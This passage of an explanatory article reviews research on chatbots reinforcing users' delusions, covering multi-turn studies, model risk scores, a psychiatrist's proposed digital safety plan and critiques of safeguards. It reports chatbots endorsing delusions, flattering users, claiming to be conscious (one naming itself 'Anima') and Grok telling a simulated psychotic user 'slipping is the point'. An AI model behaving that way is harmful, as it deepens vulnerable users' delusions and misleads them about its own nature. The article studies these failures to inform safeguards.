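Researchers can also write the user's messages themselves and study the chatbot's replies. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues had clinicians rate replies to single messages with psychotic content. Augustin and colleagues write that some of these replies were inappropriate and others only partly appropriate. Yeung and colleagues used simulated users whose delusions grew over a conversation. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the models were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at, and many real delusions probably begin that way.

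Morrin co-authored *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), which tested much longer conversations. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The conversation with GPT-5 ran to 116 turns, by which time the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious. The team then tested five models with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by prompts such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and for protective behaviour.

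| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The history had opposite effects on different models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, it first denied having any, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 became safer, treating Lee's earlier messages as signs that he was unwell. A long delusional conversation therefore doesn't necessarily make a chatbot less safe. Grok scored 1.65 with no history, so its unsafe responses didn't depend on a long conversation.

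Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two did not reliably go together. The version of GPT-4o they tested was only mildly flattering and had the lowest warmth score of the five models, yet it readily accepted Lee's premises. If this holds more widely, a company could cut a chatbot's compliments without stopping it from accepting delusions, which is more dangerous.

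The study is limited because the team generated only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and prompt, and all the histories came from a single invented user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing few models, using a loosely controlled script, and not making the AI itself the object of the delusion. The last criticism is only partly fair, given Anima.

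In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied real users instead of an invented one. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the next reply at each point. Another AI model judged the results. In the original conversations, 86.2% of ratings for delusional behaviour, which includes claiming sentience as well as endorsing a false belief, were positive. The figure was 50.3% for GPT-4o when they ran it again, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for Grok 4.20 with its reasoning mode off. They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that no family of models was free of the problem.

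The original figure is high partly because the researchers picked those stretches for their harmful replies, so some of the apparent improvement would have appeared with any model. GPT-4o also did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models were not always better. The results cover models available by August 2026, and companies replace their models so often that the rates may already be wrong for today's chatbots.

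The two studies seem to disagree about long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues found that conversation history made GPT-5.2 safer, while Moore and colleagues found that adding 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points. This may be because the story of Lee, the invented user, escalates quickly towards something a model can recognise as an illness, while a real conversation may wander for hundreds of messages. If so, the reassuring result from Nicholls and colleagues is less reliable than Moore's.

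### Does the loop close?

All these tests measure what the chatbot does. The spiral exists only if the chatbot's replies also change what the user believes, and a simulated user has no beliefs to change. Chat logs come from real people, but those people chose to share them after something had gone wrong. Someone whose psychosis is getting worse will write increasingly delusional messages, and an agreeable chatbot will echo them, whether or not the echo has any effect.

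Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate these possibilities using logs from what appear to be the same 19 people. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, an effect that then fades. They estimated the influence of the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on itself. The model fitted the logs much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. What the chatbot had just written therefore helped to predict the user's next delusional message, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

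This is the closest anyone has come to testing the whole loop, and it favours Morrin's account over the idea that the chatbot merely echoes. It still doesn't prove cause, partly because the software that labelled the messages missed about a fifth of the users' delusional ones. If it missed a user's hint at a delusion and the chatbot then spelled the delusion out, the chatbot would wrongly appear to have introduced it. Lack of sleep or worsening mania could also drive the conversation. An experiment could establish cause, but it would mean deliberately feeding people's delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical.

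They also found that the strongest influence was the chatbot's on itself, which the amplification spiral leaves out. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled, on average, the odds of it sending another, while they raised the odds of the user sending one by a little under half. Users caused sharp jumps in delusional messages that soon faded, and the chatbot kept the delusion going. None of Morrin's three traits quite covers this, because the chatbot is agreeing with its own earlier messages rather than with the user. It could keep repeating the delusion even after the user had begun to doubt it.

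### A shared madness?

Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues call the loop "bidirectional belief amplification". In *Technological folie à deux*, a July 2025 preprint that *Nature Mental Health* published in 2026, they argue that the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's biases reinforce each other. They compare this to a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion to another, usually someone close who defers to them. They also simulated conversations between a chatbot and a paranoid user in which this amplification occurred.

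Morrin's group accepts the loop but treats the name "folie à deux" as a metaphor. In classic folie à deux, a dominant partner already has the delusion and the other adopts it. A chatbot has no delusion to pass on, and according to Augustin and colleagues it holds no beliefs at all. The user and the chatbot also don't share a social world, as a couple or two sisters would. But the comparison does capture a pair drifting away from reality with nobody around to object.

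In many of the transcripts, the user brings the first odd idea and the chatbot helps turn it into a detailed story. Mehta and colleagues' results similarly suggest that users set off the sudden increases and chatbots prolong them. Folie à deux, taken literally, would instead make the chatbot the source of the delusion and the user its recipient.

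## The safeguards Morrin proposes

If a chatbot can sustain a delusion that its user has begun to doubt, a safeguard has to change what the chatbot writes. Morrin's main proposal for doing this is a digital safety plan, which a patient and a clinician write together while the patient is well. Psychiatric teams already help patients plan for relapse by listing the early signs and what to do about them. The digital version adds instructions for the patient's chatbot.

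### The digital safety plan

The plan centres on a "personalized instruction protocol", according to Sapatkin's account of the preprint. These standing instructions describe the themes of the patient's past delusions and how the patient's thinking, behaviour and mood change early in a relapse. They also allow the chatbot to "gently intervene" if those patterns return. The patient can add an "anchoring message" to their later self, which the chatbot shows them when they seem to be losing track of what is real.

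In the preprint's abstract, Morrin and his colleagues also list reflective check-ins, digital advance statements and escalation safeguards. In a check-in, the chatbot pauses and prompts the user to reflect. In a digital advance statement, the patient sets out while well how they want an AI to respond if signs of relapse appear. Escalation means bringing in other people. Morrin and his colleagues call a chatbot set up this way an "epistemic ally", a partner in preventing relapse rather than only a therapist or friend.

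Maya, an invented patient, is 27. Last year she became psychotic and believed a singer was sending her messages in song lyrics. She has recovered and uses a chatbot for work and company. She and her nurse list hidden messages and secret missions as themes of her delusions. Her warning signs are sleeping less than five hours, chatting after midnight and avoiding her sister Anna. If these appear, she wants the chatbot to stop interpreting lyrics, ask about her sleep and suggest she ring Anna or her care team.

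Seven months later, the singer releases an album. After three nights of very little sleep, Maya pastes a song into the chatbot at 3 a.m. and asks what it is telling her. The chatbot replies that the song clearly matters to her but that she asked it not to look for hidden meanings, whereas a more agreeable chatbot might find her a message. It also asks how she has been sleeping. When she answers that she no longer needs sleep, it gives her the care team's number and shows her the note she wrote: "You were this sure last time. Ring Anna before you decide anything." If she rings, her nurse might see her the next day, before she is certain enough to refuse help.

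Even in this favourable case, the chatbot finds out about Maya's sleep only because she mentions it. It can't ring Anna itself unless the company has built that feature and Maya has agreed to it.

### Why he does not tell patients to avoid AI

Morrin and his colleagues expect AI to become part of everyday life, so they don't advise patients to avoid it. Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology that clinicians should "meet people where they're at". A patient whose psychiatrist forbids chatbots may also keep using one and stop mentioning it.

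Morrin does recommend using chatbots less in some circumstances. *Playing with the dials of belief*, published in a journal in August 2026 with Luke Nicholls as an additional author, advises cutting down on overnight and very intensive use where possible. It also suggests recording what happens when a patient stops using the chatbot for a while. If the belief weakens, the chatbot may have been helping to sustain it. If the belief persists, an underlying vulnerability to psychosis becomes a likelier explanation.

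The preprint also suggests that chatbots could help some people with schizophrenia who hear hostile voices. Sapatkin explains that such people tend to hear a few distinct voices and may spend hours rehearsing arguments with them. A responsive and "predictably nonthreatening" chatbot might draw their attention away from the voices, so that they think about their next conversation with it instead.

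This idea is plausible but has no evidence behind it. It also depends on the chatbot being predictable, but Nicholls found in tests that the same model could respond very differently after a long conversation. A companion that is always available might also become the centre of a new delusion, as happened in some of the press cases.

### Advice to clinicians and families

Morrin wants clinicians to routinely ask every patient about chatbot use, and to understand the systems well enough to interpret the answers. *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that an article in *JAMA Psychiatry* also recommends asking about AI use for emotional support and health information.

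*Playing with the dials of belief* recommends that, where AI seems to be involved, clinicians record whether the patient uses it at night, talks to it by voice or lets it remember earlier chats, alongside their medication and dose. They should also ask relatives when the symptoms and the heavy use each began. Parkinson's clinics should ask these questions too, because some early cases involved patients taking drugs that mimic dopamine, which can themselves cause psychosis.

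Transcripts can help establish the timing, as they did for the Danish man and for Shah and Morrin's patient. But Morrin doesn't think a clinician can judge someone's state of mind from a transcript alone. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*, April 2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, and that someone whose writing is bizarre may be no danger to anyone.

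Morrin advises families not to attack the belief or endorse it. He told Scientific American that a direct challenge can make the person defensive and distrustful, and that relatives can encourage breaks from the chatbot. Anna might tell Maya that the messages sound exhausting and ask whether she has slept, without debating the lyrics. This takes Maya's feelings seriously without challenging or endorsing her belief, which is also how Carlbring and Andersson think a chatbot should reply.

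### What he asks of developers

In August 2025 Morrin endorsed four safeguards that the researcher Ben-Zion had proposed in *Nature*. Under his proposal, chatbots would keep reminding users that they are not human, flag language that suggests distress, and refuse emotional intimacy and certain risky topics. Companies would also have clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human-AI interaction audit their systems. Morrin's team added limits on the personal information users can share, clear rules for acceptable use, and a way to report problems and get a prompt response.

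In a conference abstract, Morrin asks developers to build in reminders, detection of psychotic content and escalation protocols "prior to widespread deployment". More than a billion people already use these systems, so companies can only add safeguards after deployment. He also wants people who have had severe mental illness to help design the safeguards. When OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would improve ChatGPT's detection of distress, he said their involvement "appears to still be missing".

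Reminders are the easiest of these safeguards to add and possibly the least useful. In Nicholls's tests, GPT-4o no longer denied being conscious after a long conversation, and a user who already believes that a company is hiding a conscious AI can read each denial as proof. Carlbring and Andersson recommend escalating worrying conversations to trained staff, but only in clinical products, where such staff exist. A general-purpose chatbot has no care team and can usually do little more than recommend a helpline.

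### The dials of belief

*Playing with the dials of belief* considers what else companies could adjust. Its authors use "dials" to mean any chatbot feature that someone can change, from memory to tone of voice. They treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, like another person's word, and argue that the dials affect how much weight a user gives that testimony.

A calculation shows why the weight matters. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are watching him, and a chatbot's reply implies the chance is 80%. If he averages the two and gives the chatbot a quarter of the weight, he ends up at 35%. If he gives it half, the same reply moves him to 50%. Real people don't average beliefs this neatly, but the example illustrates the paper's central claim.

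The paper suggests how several dials might work:

| Dial | Setting that may strengthen conviction | Setting that may temper it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recalls earlier chats, so a private story builds up | Keeps little between chats |
| Manner | Warm and agreeable | Disagrees tactfully and admits uncertainty |
| Voice | Natural and expressive | Flatter or more artificial |
| Speed | Instant replies that prolong a session | Slower replies that leave time to check elsewhere |

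Morrin and his co-authors compare these settings to psychiatric drugs, which can also change how significant things seem and how easily people revise their beliefs. They predict that people taking stimulants or dopamine-like drugs will be more easily swayed by a warm chatbot that remembers everything, and that antipsychotics will give some protection. They present the comparison as a way to generate hypotheses, and nobody has tested either prediction.

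Adjusting the same settings might also be useful in treatment. A chatbot for someone with paranoia could acknowledge their fear and occasionally suggest an innocent explanation. One for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder could refuse, at points agreed beforehand, to answer repeated requests for the same reassurance. The authors call these ideas sketches, and say that any serious use for paranoia would need a clinician's oversight and limits on session times and memory.

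Some indirect evidence suggests that a chatbot can weaken a belief. The paper cites a randomised trial in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeable chatbots tended to make people less certain of their political views. But delusions resist contrary evidence, so neither result shows that arguing with a chatbot would help a psychotic patient.

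Whoever controls these settings could also use them to manipulate people. The paper describes hypothetical politicians who offer supportive chatbot versions of themselves that adapt to each voter, and it uses the word "spiralware" for products designed to produce feelings of revelation. Companies can also do harm by accident. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and according to the paper, OpenAI has not released data on how the change affected users.

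They therefore want companies to assess major changes in advance, announce them and monitor the effects, including any rise in overnight use. Users should be able to limit a chatbot's memory, set it to challenge them more or restrict night-time access, and a very sycophantic persona should carry a health warning. They also propose a version of Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. This would collect cases that now reach researchers mainly through the press, although reports alone could not show how common the harm is.

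### Judging the whole conversation

Morrin thinks most tests of chatbot safeguards measure the wrong thing. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that they score a single reply, often the last, even though the harm builds up over days or weeks. If two chatbots both ended a 12-turn conversation by recommending a doctor, a test of the final reply would score them equally, even if one had questioned the delusion from the second turn and the other had endorsed it for 11 turns.

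Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to report when a chatbot first confirms a delusion, how its replies change and whether its warnings persist. One test, Psychosis-bench, already does some of this over 12 turns. Another AI model scores each reply for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and offering help. Morrin and colleagues note that many multi-turn tests stop at five turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges.

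They also want to measure how chatbot conversations affect the people who have them. After a short conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how much they want to continue, then find out how they slept. Patients could donate their transcripts, which researchers would link to hospital admissions and changes in medication. This would cost far more than having software score transcripts, but it is the only part of the proposal that could show whether replies that look safer leave anyone better off.

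### What developers have changed

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it published results from a 40-turn test. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic published results in December 2025 from conversations that seem to have lasted 15 turns, but gave only overall scores. OpenAI's format is closer to what Morrin wants because it shows where performance declines. But both tests were about suicide and self-harm, so they provide little evidence about delusions.

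Outside tests of how ChatGPT responds to psychotic content have been less encouraging. In the *JAMA Psychiatry* study mentioned in the previous section, Elaine Shen's team gave three versions of ChatGPT, including GPT-5, 79 psychotic prompts and 79 matched ordinary ones, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. Psychiatric News quotes their conclusion that every version failed at a rate that would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context". eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that, in a separate role-play, GPT-5 went along with a psychologist or psychiatrist posing as "the next Einstein".

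The later GPT-5.2 did much better in Nicholls's tests, as did Claude Opus 4.5, so at least some companies can make safer models. But progress has been uneven. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Grok telling a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis that "slipping is the point". None of these companies appears to offer anything like Morrin's full plan, which includes a patient's own warning signs and a way to reach their care team.

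### Would the safeguards work?

According to the preprint's abstract, the protocols "must be urgently trialled". There is no known published trial of the digital safety plan, and Morrin's papers from April and August 2026 don't report one. It is unknown whether the plan prevents or delays relapses.

The plan's most obvious weakness is that people who are becoming psychotic often stop recognizing that they are ill. Maya could delete her instructions at 3 a.m., or open a different chatbot that doesn't have them. Locking the instructions would keep her from deleting them but not from switching chatbots, and it would put her earlier wishes ahead of her current ones based on a chatbot's guess about her health. The plan is probably most likely to work in the first days of a relapse, while she still half remembers why she wrote it.

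valethrum says that people in AI-companion communities already write safety protocols of this kind voluntarily, with grounding exercises, escalation routes and explicit permission for the AI to disagree. This suggests that some heavy users accept the idea, though valethrum belongs to one of these communities and gives no figures on whether the protocols work.

A plan based on past delusions also can't help someone who has never had any. In most of the Vanderbilt cases where chatbots seemed to have worsened a patient's psychosis, the patient was in a first episode, so there was no earlier episode to base a plan on. These patients would have to rely on the safeguards that companies build in for all users.

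Those safeguards have to recognise a delusion, and Looi, Allison and colleagues say in *Illusions of intelligence, connection and reality* that language models cannot do this. That claim is now too strong, since GPT-5.2 did it in Nicholls's tests. *Delusion Is Not a Bug*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that a delusion is a structure of conviction that gives someone's world a stable meaning, not simply a false belief. Software that checks statements for truth could therefore flag a novelist or a religious believer and miss a patient whose sentences each sound reasonable.

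Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if it screened every user. At OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, 700 in a million users would show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. Among 1,000 patients with safety plans, of whom 200 were relapsing, the same detector would flag 180 correctly and only eight by mistake. This is a strong argument for personal plans over universal detection, at least for any response as intrusive as contacting a relative.

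However, personal plans reduce privacy. Maya has to give a technology company details of her psychosis, although Morrin also wants to limit the personal information that people share with chatbots. His proposals for research include anonymisation and strict access controls, but a plan that involves contacting her sister can't be anonymous. Memory creates a similar conflict, because a chatbot that doesn't retain earlier chats is less likely to build up a delusion but can't detect that Maya has been awake for three nights.

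The intervention itself might do harm. valethrum writes that a sudden suggestion to take a break can feel like "a system betrayal" to someone who relies on a chatbot for support. The user apologises for talking too much, the chatbot says it loves their company, and the attachment deepens. Morrin and colleagues share part of this concern. They compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. They also cite research linking early endings in psychotherapy to worse outcomes, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove that any chatbot rule is harmful. Maya might take an interruption better because she asked for it, and a trial could test this.

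valethrum would rather put the check in the user's hands, with a button that asks whether a claim is true in a fresh conversation. Going by Nicholls's results, this would probably help with GPT-4o but not with Grok, which was unsafe even in a fresh conversation. It would also help only if a person who felt certain chose to press the button.

The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla objects to the emphasis on "AI literacy", which he thinks shifts responsibility from companies to users. He argues that companies design chatbots to seem like people and promote them as superhuman experts, so users who come to see them as godlike have not simply misunderstood. He compares the focus on literacy to the way the gambling industry directed attention towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. Ms A, the patient who thought her dead brother had left an AI version of himself, became deluded even though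 she understood how language models work.

Jutla was responding to Pierre's report on Ms A, and his objection applies only partly to Morrin, who mainly wants clinicians to become literate in AI but also asks companies to change their products. Still, the safety plan leaves much of the work to patients and overstretched clinics, while the company only has to follow their instructions. If a chatbot encourages delusions by default, a patient shouldn't have to write a document asking it to stop.
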